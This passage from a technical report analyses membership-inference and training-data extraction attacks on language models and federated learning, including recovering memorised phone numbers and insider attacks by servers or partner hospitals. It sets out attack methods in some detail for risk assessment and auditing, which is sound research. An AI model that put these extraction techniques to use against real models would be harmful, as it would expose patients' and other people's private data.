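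In a simple first version, they generated 200,000 passages of 256 tokens each with GPT-2 from an empty prompt and ranked them by perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the model's average loss per token. Low perplexity means that the model predicted the text well, so this is the loss attack applied to the model's own output. It found software licences and the user guidelines of a streaming site, but apparently nothing rare. Most of the false positives were repetitive text, such as "I love you" over and over. GPT-2 gives such text a high probability whether or not it was trained on it.

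Carlini and colleagues then made the output more varied. In one set of 200,000 passages they made the model's first 20 or so word choices more random, and in another they started each passage with a few words from a web page. They also tried five more scores. Four of these compare the perplexity with another measure of how predictable the text is: its perplexity under one of two smaller GPT-2 models, its perplexity in lower case, or its size after compression with zlib. The fifth is the lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens.

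The compression score divides the logarithm of the perplexity by the compressed size, and a low result suggests memorisation. To use invented figures, a page of "I love you" might have a perplexity of 1.2 and compress to 30 bytes, which gives 0.18/30 = 0.006. A paragraph of a real letter might have a perplexity of 1.6 and compress to 400 bytes, which gives 0.47/400 = 0.001. The compression score therefore ranks the letter first, although the repetitive page has the lower perplexity.

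Pairing each of three sets of passages with each of six scores gave 18 combinations. For each combination, Carlini and colleagues inspected 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked passages. They searched the web for matching text, and OpenAI checked the passages against the training data. The table shows how many of each 100 were memorised.

| Score | Empty prompt | More random opening | Opening from a web page |
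|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Compared with lower-case text | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |

About a third of the inspected passages (604 of 1,800) were distinct memorised examples. The membership test made the search practical, because 600,000 passages were too many to read. The choice of test also mattered. With an empty prompt, the compression score found more than six times as many memorised passages as perplexity did.

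The compression score mostly found common text such as news headlines and licences, and only one random-looking string that might be a password or an identifier. Comparison with the smallest GPT-2 model found 13 such strings, probably because a small model can memorise widely copied text but not a string from a single page.

A memorised passage can also be false. GPT-2 produced a news article about the real murder of a woman in 2013, but named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. Both parts came from training data, so a membership test might well have classified the whole article as training data. A hospital's language model could join one patient's name to another's diagnosis in the same way.

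This attack recovers whatever the model happens to produce. An attacker who wants one person's data needs a prompt that leads the model to it, and a few words are rarely enough. Carlini and colleagues found 273 passages by prompting GPT-2 with the openings of web pages, but they could not reliably reproduce any of them by giving it the same opening again. When they supplied all the text that came before the memorised part, they could reproduce nearly all of them.

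### Ten thousand telephone numbers

Suppose a hospital trained a language model on Ana's discharge letter, and an attacker has a copy of the letter with the last four digits of her phone number blacked out. The attacker can fill in the gap in 10,000 ways and run a membership test on each version.

If the test has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it will flag about

$$9{,}999 \times 0.001 \approx 10$$

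wrong numbers. Even if it never misses the right one, the attacker is left with about eleven numbers and no way to choose between them. Each candidate has a prior of 1 in 10,000, so this is the problem of low priors from the previous section in a more extreme form.

Real tests also miss most members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10. At those rates, the attacker would usually get about ten wrong numbers and not the right one. LiRA's stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate to 0.001% and the true-positive rate to 2.2%. The attacker would then get no result nearly nine times in ten, and a number that passed would be Ana's only about 18% of the time.

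The attacker could drop the threshold and take the candidate with the highest score, but this works only if the right number scores higher than all 9,999 others. Even a test with an AUC of 0.99 would on average rank about 100 wrong numbers above the right one.

How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can check the candidates in some other way. An attacker with eleven possible telephone numbers can ring them all. One with eleven possible PINs for a bank card that locks after three wrong attempts is much less likely to succeed, and one with eleven possible test results may have no way to check any of them.

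The calculation also overstates the attacker's chances, because it assumes that the wrong versions behave like ordinary non-members. They are near-duplicates of the real letter, differing only in four digits. If the model trained on the letter, it will probably give all 10,000 versions a low loss. In the experiment described earlier, LiRA flagged near-duplicates of news articles as members 99.7% of the time, and at that rate nearly every number would pass the test.

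The attacker can avoid this problem by scoring only the digits, given the text before them, so that the shared text does not hide the difference. If the model generates text, the attacker can also ask it to continue the letter from "Telephone:" and test only the numbers it produces, instead of every possible number. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, twenty candidates would yield 0.02 false hits on average. The actual false-positive rate would be higher, because the model proposes numbers to which it already gives a high probability. Ana's number may not be among the twenty, but it probably will be if the model has memorised it.

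### Continuing a known passage

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) measured how much the choice of membership test matters in this kind of attack in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. Their main target was the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3. They took 1,000 passages of 100 tokens from a public benchmark. Each passage occurs only once in GPT-Neo's training data. The attacker knows the first 50 tokens of a passage and has to recover the next 50 exactly. The attacker can see the probability of each token but not the model's parameters.

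For each opening, Al Sahili and colleagues had the model generate 20 continuations and ranked them with a membership test. With the simplest test, the likelihood of the continuation given the opening, the top-ranked continuation was exactly right for 50.8% of the openings. They tried ten other tests, and the best, Min-K%, reached 51.0%. It averages only the least likely fifth of the tokens, on the theory that even the least predictable words of a memorised passage should be fairly likely. Some elaborate tests did worse than plain likelihood, and comparing the text with its lower-case version reached only 43.7%.

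The result was similar on 15,000 passages, where the best test raised the share recovered from 49.0% to 49.2%. For other models too, no test improved on likelihood by more than half a percentage point, although the share recovered rose with model size, from about 20% for a model with 125 million parameters to 71% for one with 6 billion. The method of generating the continuations made a larger difference. With likelihood as the ranking test, the worst method recovered 45.0% of the passages and the best 50.8%.

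This differs from the GPT-2 results, in which perplexity was the worst score, probably because the two attacks compare different things. Carlini and colleagues ranked unrelated passages, so text that is easy for any model to predict ranked highest. Al Sahili and colleagues ranked continuations of the same opening, which are about equally hard to predict, so a more sophisticated test has little difference in difficulty to correct for.

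The benchmark uses passages that are fairly easy to extract, so the 50.8% does not indicate a typical rate of leakage. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues described earlier, almost none of the records with the highest membership scores were extractable.

### Filtering out wrong answers

An attacker who always accepts the top continuation is wrong about half the time. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore also used the membership tests to decide which of the 1,000 top-ranked continuations to keep.

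Specialised tests did better here. The best was their own test, S-ReCaLL, which compares the loss on a continuation alone with the loss on the same continuation after its opening. A stock phrase such as "please contact us with any questions" is fairly predictable in both cases. A memorised telephone number is hard to predict alone but easy to predict after its opening, so the ratio of the first loss to the second is high. S-ReCaLL reached an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.826 for plain likelihood.

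The table converts their error rates into numbers of passages, assuming that 508 of the 1,000 continuations are right and 492 are wrong.

| Filter | Right ones kept when 5% of wrong ones pass | Wrong ones kept when 95% of right ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 189 | 257 |
| S-ReCaLL | 208 | 207 |

With the strict setting, about 25 wrong continuations pass each filter, whether it uses likelihood or S-ReCaLL. Precision is 88% with likelihood and 89% with S-ReCaLL, which also finds 19 more passages. With the loose setting, precision falls to 65% with likelihood and 70% with S-ReCaLL. Al Sahili and colleagues raised the AUC to 0.913 by combining all the tests, but they had to train a classifier on extractions they knew to be right or wrong. An attacker would rarely have enough of these.

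They also confirmed that it is better to score the continuation without the shared opening. Scoring the two together lowered the AUC for likelihood from 0.826 to 0.700.

Specialised membership tests barely improve on likelihood when the attacker is choosing between continuations, and improve on it modestly when the attacker is deciding whether to trust one. Membership inference is still useful for extraction, because likelihood is itself the simplest membership test. Filtering by likelihood alone raises precision from 51% to 88%, although it discards more than three-fifths of the correct answers.

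An attacker who can see inside the model may be able to recover more data with a stronger test. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) built a membership test from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They replaced the earlier membership scores with this test in an attack like the one on GPT-2, and report that the attack extracted more training data than the best previous methods.

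Their test is very accurate on some benchmarks, with an AUC above 0.99 on one made from Wikipedia articles. But that benchmark's members are older articles than its non-members, and Al Sahili and colleagues cite evidence that word counts alone can separate members from non-members in such benchmarks, without using the model. On a benchmark designed to avoid this problem, the AUC was about 0.73 for Wikipedia text, though still about 0.99 for computer code.

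This test requires white-box access to the model, which a customer would not have. To train a classifier, the attacker also needs texts that it knows to be members or non-members. A hospital in a federation would have both, because it receives the global model, knows which of its own records it trained on, and can hold others back as non-members.

### Telephone numbers in fine-tuned models

In a separate experiment, the closest to the case of Ana's letter, Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They mixed 2,000 emails that contained a telephone number with 14,500 ordinary ones. Half of the 2,000 appeared once in the training data, and the rest appeared two to five times. They trained the models for three passes through the data.

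The attacker gave the model the text before the number and took its most likely continuation, without generating alternatives. The table shows how often this produced the exact number.

| Model | 1 copy of the email | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

These rates are high, but some of the numbers may not have come from the fine-tuning. The Enron emails have been public for about two decades, so the original models may already have been trained on them. A number in one person's signature may also appear in other emails in the collection.

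The attacker still needs to know which answers to trust, and likelihood worked well for this. It separated right numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.906 for Llama and 0.913 for Qwen. S-ReCaLL was slightly better for Qwen, at 0.927, but worse for Llama, at 0.871. An attacker who didn't know in advance which test suited the model would have little reason to use anything more complicated than likelihood.

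The figure for a single copy is worrying for a hospital. If its model behaved like these two, removing duplicate letters would lower the risk considerably but still leave a third or more of the numbers exposed. The attacker needs the text that comes before the number, which a former employee, a relative or another clinic might have but a stranger probably would not.

### What theory guarantees

Several theorems say when a membership test can be turned into an attack that recovers data. The simplest concerns attribute inference, where the attacker has a record with one value missing. Salem and colleagues restate a result by Yeom and colleagues, which uses the following attack. The attacker picks one of the $m$ possible values at random, fills it in, tests the completed record for membership and gives that value as the answer only if the test is positive. If the known part and the missing value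 together determine the whole record, then

$$\text{Adv}_{\text{attribute}} = \frac{1}{m}\,\text{Adv}_{\text{membership}}$$

Attribute advantage is how much more often the attacker finds the right value for members than for non-members. Subtracting the success rate on non-members matters because a model that has learned what smokers' lungs look like may help an attacker guess that a patient smokes. That would work equally well for patients whose records were not in the training data.

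If the missing value is whether Ana smokes, $m$ is 2 and the attacker keeps half the advantage of the membership test. For the last four digits of her telephone number, $m$ is 10,000, so even a perfect test gives an advantage of only 0.0001. The advantage shrinks because the attacker tries only one value. An attacker can instead test every value and, if several pass, choose the one most common in the population. This can work much better, but false positives then accumulate, as they did with the 10,000 letters.

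Yeom and colleagues also proved the other direction, that any attack on a missing value can serve as a membership test with the same advantage. The tester hides the value, runs the attack, and guesses "member" if the attack gets the value right. A model that resists all membership tests therefore also resists attribute inference in this sense.

Salem and colleagues extend the first result to whole records. They turn any membership attack into a reconstruction attack whose advantage is the membership advantage divided by the number of possible records. This guaranteed advantage is negligible for realistic data, even though the reconstruction attacker already knows every other training record. For a shopping history with 600 yes-or-no entries, the divisor is $2^{600}$.

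A model can resist ordinary membership inference but not reconstruction because the reconstruction attacker knows more. Salem and colleagues show that a model that resists membership attackers who know as much as the reconstruction attacker also resists reconstruction.

### From membership to whole training sets

*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) makes stronger assumptions and proves a much stronger result, that a sufficiently accurate membership test can recover a large part of a training set. In the theorem, the attacker designs the data distribution and draws a finite list of candidate records from it. The training set is a random sample from that list. After training, the attacker receives the model and tests every candidate.

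For a training set of $n$ records and a small allowed failure probability $\delta$, the list has $n^2/\delta$ candidates, and the false-positive rate must be on the order of $\delta^2/n^2$. The product of the two, about $\delta$, is the expected number of false positives, so with high probability every record the attacker recovers is a real training record. The expected number recovered is roughly $n$ times the test's true-positive rate.

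The arithmetic is the same as for the telephone numbers, but on a larger scale. With 1,000 training records and $\delta$ = 1%, there are 100 million candidates, and the false-positive rate has to be about one in ten billion. At its strict threshold on CIFAR-10, LiRA had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. If it performed equally well here, the attacker would recover about 22 real records mixed with about 1,000 false ones.

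When there are too many possible records to test each one, Levi and Dagan divide them into a manageable number of categories, each of which contains an enormous number of records. For each category, the attacker uses the model's parameters to work out which record is most likely to have been in the training data, and tests only that one. The method therefore needs white-box access as well as a dataset built for the purpose.

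This construction shows that, for a simple class of learning problems, no method that trains on about as little data as accuracy allows can be both accurate and safe from reconstruction on every distribution. If such a method is accurate on all of them, an attacker could recover a constant fraction of the training set in a reasonable time on at least one.

Levi and Dagan state that this is a worst case and does not show that any particular model is vulnerable. The attacker chooses the distribution to suit the learning method. The problems have convex, or bowl-shaped, loss functions, which neural networks generally do not. The number of features per record must also grow at least as fast as $n^8$, where $n$ is the number of training records. For only 100 records, that means around $10^{16}$ features, before constants and logarithmic factors, while a hospital record might have a few hundred.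 The theorem rules out a general guarantee that models which leak membership never leak records, but we can infer very little from it about Ana's hospital.

### Federated language models

None of these experiments attacked a federated model. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo each had a single developer, and Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned their models on one pooled collection of emails. The formal games describe a fixed sequence of steps, which Salem and colleagues say makes them a poor fit for federated learning, where many parties act at once. Any conclusion about a federation of hospitals is therefore an inference from other settings.

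Much of the attack should carry over to a finished federated model, because it answers queries like any other model. A customer who can see token probabilities could have it continue Ana's letter and score the results in the same way. How much the model would have memorised is harder to predict. Averaging across fifty hospitals should weaken the influence of a letter that only one of them holds. But that hospital may train on the letter again in every round, and in the Enron experiment repetition made extraction much easier.

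The server is in a better position than the customer if it sees each hospital's model separately. It could use each model to continue the letter, then compare the probabilities that the models assign to the results. If one model gave a number a far higher probability than the others did, the server would have a good candidate for Ana's number and for the hospital that treated her.

Another hospital in the federation sees only the averaged model, but it may know how the letters begin, because hospitals in the same network often use the same templates. It would also need text specific to Ana, such as her name and admission date, because the same template wording precedes every patient's number. It might have this text if it had referred her.

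## When black-box access is the realistic assumption

The third claim in the case for concern is that a realistic attacker has only black-box access. If so, the attacks to worry about are those that need only black-box access, which any customer of a finished model could try. But the server and the clients in a federation have more access.

### Grades of access

"Black-box" and "white-box" each cover several situations. In the table below, each attacker also has everything in the rows above.

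| What the attacker sees | What this makes possible | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Checking whether the model's answer is right | Customer of a service that returns bare answers |
| Confidence scores or token probabilities | Computing the loss on a record | Customer of a service that returns scores |
| Parameters of the finished model | Computing gradients and the output of every layer | Anyone who downloads a published model |
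| Global models from several rounds | Following how the model's loss on a record changes during training | Clients, and eavesdroppers who can read the traffic |
| Each client's updates | Testing one client's model separately | Server, unless secure aggregation hides them |

*White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) further divides scores into the loss on the correct label and the full response for all classes. A service may return less than either, such as only its top answer and that answer's score. If a model gives Ana's true diagnosis a probability of 20% and a wrong one 70%, an attacker who sees only the top answer and its score knows that the true diagnosis got at most 30%, but cannot compute the loss.

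### What the attacker already knows

Access is separate from background knowledge, which is what the attacker knows before querying the model. Many black-box attacks need a lot of background knowledge. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) distinguishes two black-box attackers. One has data similar to the training set and uses it to train a shadow model. The other has some of the training records and can learn from the target model's responses to them, without a shadow model.

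Some definitions combine access to the model with knowledge of its training data. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) defines white-box access as including the full training set, although it also notes that an attacker who has the full set has no membership left to infer. It defines grey-box access, its intermediate category, as black-box access plus part of the training data.

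*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open language model OLMo 2, always lets the attacker see the probability of each token in a document, but varies the reference models that the attacker can compare the target with. At one extreme the attacker has no reference model, and at the other it has one that no real attacker could get. In between, the attacker retrains a model from the published recipe.

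A hospital is well placed to attack its partners because it has the model's parameters, similar data and records it knows were used in training, and it knows the training procedure.

### The case for black-box access

A federation of hospitals has at most about a hundred clients, but a diagnostic service built on its model might have thousands of users. Bai and colleagues note that when one organisation trains a model on pooled data, the attacker is usually a customer who sees mainly the model's outputs.

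Companies also rarely give customers more than outputs. Jebreel and colleagues reviewed only black-box attacks because attackers often cannot get the parameters, and because the researchers consider loss-based attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones. *LeakBoost* (2026) agrees that white-box attacks require high privileges, but argues that they typically get a stronger signal. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) says that white-box access to commercial language models is rarely realistic, and argues that many services do not provide even scores.

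A third argument is that black-box attacks also work for people with more access. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model and read its outputs, so an attack that succeeds for a customer will succeed for an insider with the same background knowledge. However, an insider's attack may still succeed when a black-box attack fails.

The risk depends on both the number of possible attackers and whether they have a particular patient's record and a reason to test it. Most customers have neither, but a partner hospital may have treated the same patient.

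### What commercial services return

Companies that sell access to language models have more than once changed what they return to users. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the log probability of each token in the model's reply and up to five likely alternatives at each position.

This does not directly give the loss on a text the attacker supplies. The attacker could submit the opening of Ana's letter, ask for one more token, look for the letter's real next token among the alternatives, and repeat with a longer opening, using one query per token. When the real token is not listed, the attacker learns only that its probability was no higher than that of the least likely token listed.

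Many newer models return less. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes a GPT-5 series error message that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In a January 2026 thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer reported that those two models returned log probabilities when reasoning was switched off.

Google added log probabilities to its Vertex AI service in 2025, and Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Users later complained that the feature had gone. One reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped accepting requests for log probabilities that day. Another user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned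 log probabilities but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not.

Anthropic has an interface that lets developers use OpenAI's software with Claude models. Its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists log probabilities among the settings the interface ignores.

The forum posts are individual reports, but they fit the view that customers often get only text. The extraction experiments in the previous section relied on token probabilities, so this weakens the claim that membership tests help to extract data from commercial services. A hospital that sells access to a classifier decides for itself whether to return scores.

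### Attackers inside the federation

In a federation, the server sends the parameters to the clients, so nobody has to steal them. An insider could carry out 21 of the 24 attacks on federated learning in Bai and colleagues' table, by this report's count. Bai and colleagues also note that in a small federation one of the clients may act as the server. A hospital in that role would see every partner's updates unless the federation hid them.

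*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) is the classic study of what such insiders can learn. Its attack relies on the gradient of the loss on a single record. Training pushes the average gradient over the training set towards zero, so the gradient on a member tends to be smaller than the gradient on a non-member. *ImpMIA* (2025), another white-box attack, uses the size of this gradient as a baseline.

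Nasr and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise members from these gradients, the target model's layer outputs and loss, and the correct label. Their attacker had a lot of background knowledge. On CIFAR-100, it already knew that 25,000 of the 50,000 training images were members and that 5,000 other images were not.

Their first target was a DenseNet, a large image classifier that others had trained on CIFAR-100 and published. The white-box attack was 74.3% accurate on equal numbers of members and non-members. The paper reports the black-box attack's accuracy as 54.5% in the introduction but 67.7% in the results table.

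The higher figure, 67.7%, is more plausible. The model classified all of its training images correctly and 82% of new ones, so an attacker who guessed "member" whenever the model was right would already be 59% accurate. If the higher figure is correct, access to the parameters added 6.6 percentage points to the attack's accuracy, about a third of what the introduction implies.

All of that gain came from the gradients. When the attacker used the outputs of the inner layers without the gradients, accuracy stayed at 67.7%. On Texas hospital records, gradients raised accuracy from 63.0% to 68.3%. On AlexNet, an older image classifier, they raised it only from 74.2% to 75.1%. AlexNet had overfitted so badly that guessing "member" whenever the model classified an example correctly would have been about 77.5% accurate, better than either attack. The study's black-box attacks were therefore not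 the best possible, and some of the apparent benefit of white-box access may come from comparing it with weak black-box attacks.

### Watching and interfering with training

Nasr and colleagues then simulated federations of four clients. A passive attacker only observed the models, while an active one could use gradient ascent, changing the parameters to raise the loss on a target record before sending them on. If a client has that record in its training data, its next round of training sharply lowers the loss again; otherwise the loss stays high. An active server could also isolate a client by withholding the other clients' contributions, so its model kept more traces of its own data.

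| Attacker | DenseNet on CIFAR-100 | Texas hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Client, passive | 72.2% | 62.4% |
| Client, gradient ascent | 76.7% | 66.4% |
| Server, passive | 79.2% | 66.4% |
| Server, gradient ascent | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| Server, isolation | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| Server, isolation and gradient ascent | 87.3% | 71.7% |

Nasr and colleagues attribute the 87.3% to isolation in their introduction, but it required gradient ascent as well.

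The passive server did better than the passive client on both datasets, as expected, since it sees each client's model before averaging. The size of the gap on CIFAR-100 is less certain because there were too few images for four separate datasets, so the clients' data overlapped in the experiment where a client was the attacker. Nasr and colleagues also tested gradient ascent on only 100 members and 100 non-members at a time, which makes small improvements hard to distinguish from chance.

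The timing of the snapshots mattered far more. Against AlexNet, a server's attack was 57.4% accurate when it used five versions of a client's model from the 5th to the 25th pass through the data, and 85.1% accurate when it used five versions from the 100th to the 300th pass. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the model learns general features early in training and outliers later.

The client's attack became weaker as the federation grew. Against AlexNet, the attack was 89.0% accurate with two clients and 67.2% accurate with five. Nasr and colleagues did not test close to the hundreds of phones in a typical round, but the trend suggests that one phone would learn little about another this way.

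These accuracies also assume that half the tested records are members. If only 1% were members, and the 87.3% attack had the same error rate on members and non-members, only about 6.5% of the records it flagged would be members. The study shows that insiders can get a stronger signal than customers, but it does not establish that they could confidently identify individual patients.

### Whether the loss is enough

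Researchers also disagree about whether the parameters help in principle. Sablayrolles and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the best possible attack uses only the loss. They treat training as random, and assume that the probability of ending up with parameters $\theta$ after training on records $z_1, \dots, z_n$ is

$$P(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta, z_i)\Big)$$

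This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics. Models with a low total loss on the training data are likely, and the temperature $T$ sets how random the training is.

Adding a record $z$ to the training set multiplies the right-hand side by $e^{-\ell(\theta, z)/T}$. After rescaling so that the probabilities still add up to 1, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for membership is

$$\frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{T}$$

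$\tau(z)$ is roughly the typical loss on $z$ of models that did not train on it. Everything else about the parameters cancels out. An attacker who doesn't know the other training records has to average over what they could be, but each calculation still uses only the target's loss on $z$.

In the earlier example, the target model's loss on Ana's record was 0.03, and shadow models trained without her record typically had a loss of about 0.31. If $T$ is 0.1, the target model is $e^{2.8}$, or about 16, times as likely if Ana's record was in the training data. If $T$ is 1, it is only about 1.3 times as likely, because training with more randomness reveals less about any one record.

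Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the Boltzmann assumption. They argue that it fits a special training method that adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps of a finite size on small random batches. Using recent theory about where this process settles, they find that the probability of the final parameters depends not only on the training loss but also on gradients and the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

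Leaving out the terms for regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), their score for a record is

$$\frac{\ell}{1+\mu} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{n}\,\|H^{-1}g\|^2 + 2\,(H^{-1}G)\cdot(H^{-1}g)\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the record, $g$ is its gradient, $G$ is the average gradient on the other training records, $H$ is the Hessian and $n$ is the number of records. The learning rate $\lambda$ and the momentum $\mu$ are settings of the training procedure. The first term in the large brackets measures how strongly the record pulls on the parameters, and the second measures whether it pulls in the same direction as the rest of the data. Nobody can compute either from outputs alone.

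Suri and colleagues assume that the loss is roughly bowl-shaped near the point where training settles, and that removing the record does not noticeably change the Hessian or the minimum loss. They expect the second assumption to hold for large datasets, provided the record is not an outlier. That condition excludes many of the unusual patients who are most exposed to membership inference.

### Testing the white-box prediction

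Suri and colleagues turned their score into the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA) and compared it with LiRA, which needs only black-box access. The table shows the AUC and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Dataset | LiRA: AUC | IHA: AUC | LiRA: TPR | IHA: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
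| Pictures of clothing | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

The large gain on shopping histories supports the theory, but the result for digits fits it less well. Suri and colleagues chose the digits task and a simple model to match the assumption about the shape of the loss, yet IHA did slightly worse than LiRA. Access to the parameters is also of little use without a good way to exploit them. Another white-box attack, based on how strongly a record influences the model's loss on that same record, had the same AUC as the plain loss attack on all three datasets.

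The attack is also hard to scale. One of the neural networks tested had a single hidden layer of 32 units, and another had only 6. The full Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with a million parameters would need a trillion entries. Approximations avoid storing the full Hessian, but they took 85 seconds per record even on a small model.

The most serious limitation is that the attacker needs all the other training records to compute $G$. On a smaller set of shopping histories, IHA had a true-positive rate of 19.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when the attacker had all of those records. With a random 90% of them, the true-positive rate fell to 4.2%, still above LiRA's 2.8%, and with 80% it fell to 1.6%.

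Suri and colleagues therefore tried to find out whether the parameters or the extra knowledge explained the improvement. IHA achieved an AUC of 0.791, against 0.737 for a black-box attack that also knew all the other records. But ordinary LiRA, which lacked that knowledge, scored 0.767. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the black-box attack with the extra knowledge cannot have been making the best use of it. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far the best white-box attack would outperform the best black-box attack.

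They recommend IHA for audits and do not claim that it is a practical attack. A hospital that trained a model alone has the parameters and all the records, so it can run IHA without setting data aside for shadow models.

### Matching the test to the attacker

Black-box access is a realistic assumption for a customer of a closed service, but a realistic test also has to match what that customer sees and knows. Testing with LiRA, using exact scores and hundreds of shadow models, would overstate the threat from someone who gets only labels and has little similar data. Someone who downloads a finished model has white-box access to that single model.

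Neither describes a partner hospital, which has a series of models and can influence the next one. Even if Sablayrolles and colleagues are right about the loss, their theorem only compares two ways of examining the same trained model, so it does not imply that a customer who sees the last global model can learn as much as a client who has kept the earlier ones, or as a server that has each hospital's local model. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can get the exact loss and estimate $\tau(z)$, which a customer who sees only labels cannot do.

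If five hospitals test their finished model through its public interface and find almost no leakage, they still know little about what the server could have learned during training. Averaging may have diluted the traces of one small hospital's patients in the finished model, while that hospital's own updates still contained them.

IHA would be of limited use to a single client. Haiti has about 60% of the patients in the HIV data, and when the attacker knew a random 60% of the other records in the shopping experiment, IHA's true-positive rate was only 0.9%. If all the other sites pooled their records to attack one small clinic, they would come much closer to having the knowledge IHA requires. However, Suri and colleagues derived the attack for ordinary training, not federated averaging.

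## What attacks on federated clients have achieved

Researchers usually test attacks on federated clients in a simulated federation. They divide a public dataset among a few clients, train a shared model and check how well an attacker can recognise the training records. Some give the attacker only the finished model's outputs, while others provide every update from every client, and the results differ greatly.

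### Querying the finished model

Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Res-MIA*, tested the attacker with the fewest resources. They divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 equally among ten clients and trained an image classifier by federated averaging. The attacker has an image and can see the finished model's confidence scores, but has no other data, no shadow models and no known members.

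The attack assumes that a model recognises its training images partly by their fine detail, so its confidence in them should fall further when the detail disappears. The attacker coarsens the image in five steps. Each step halves the resolution, until a 32 × 32 image has become a single pixel enlarged to full size. If $c_k$ is the model's confidence after $k$ steps in the class it originally chose, the score is the average drop per step:

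$$S = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(c_{k-1}-c_k) = \frac{c_0-c_5}{5}$$

The intermediate steps cancel out, leaving the model's confidence in the original image minus its confidence in a flat square of the image's average colour. Suppose the model assigns 99% confidence to "frog" for each of two photographs, but 30% for a flat square of the first photograph's average colour and 5% for a flat square of the second's. The second photograph is then more likely to be a member, whereas the loss attack would treat the two photographs alike.

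In a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the loss attack. At the threshold where it identified 80% of members, it also flagged 19% of non-members. If 1% of the candidate records were members, only about 4% of the records it flagged would be members.

The AUC fell to 0.72 when Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki enlarged the coarsened images smoothly instead of in blocks. This is puzzling because, by the formula, the change should hardly matter, since a single pixel becomes the same flat square either way. The published description may omit something the attack depends on.

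### The NIST genomics challenge

NIST (2025) invited the public to attack federated models trained on genomic data, to test how well differential privacy protects clients from a server they cannot trust. It used data from soybean plants in place of patient data. Each plant's record had 125,767 gene variants, from which the models predicted one of four seed-coat colours. NIST divided the plants into five groups, gave one group to each of four clients and kept the fifth as non-members.

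*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry with the best overall score for membership inference. The attacker is the server, but the rules only let it query each client's own model. It also colludes with client 4, so it knows which records that client trained on. For each client, it has 23 to 95 plant records that may or may not be members and 20 to 83 that are certainly not. A real server would also have the clients' parameters, but it might not have a colluding client.

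These records are too few to train useful shadow models. De Carvalho Bertoli instead trained seven standard classifiers on the outputs of the clients' models, treating all the uncertain records as members. For client 4, 10 of the 23 uncertain records were actually non-members. De Carvalho Bertoli then used client 4's true members to train another classifier to combine the seven scores with the model's loss, and adjusted it to each of the other clients using that client's certain non-members.

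NIST scored the entries on 73 test records. For each record, the attacker had to name the client that had trained on it or answer that none had.

| Training | Correct answers out of 73 | Accuracy | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 39 | 53.42% | 30.14% |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 28 | 38.36% | 28.77% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 18 | 24.66% | 27.40% |

Assigning records at random gets about 26% right, or 19 of the 73. At $\varepsilon = 200$, the attack scored about 2.4 standard deviations above that, so some leakage probably remained, although the attack's lead over the next-best entry could be chance. At $\varepsilon = 10$, it did no better than guessing. Collusion seems not to have revealed any answers directly, since the paper's counts imply that none of the 73 records came from client 4.

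The 53% here is twice what guessing achieves. De Carvalho Bertoli compares it with the 53% to 60% that good attacks typically reach on standard datasets, which is misleading because those attacks are tested on a yes-or-no question, where guessing is right 50% of the time.

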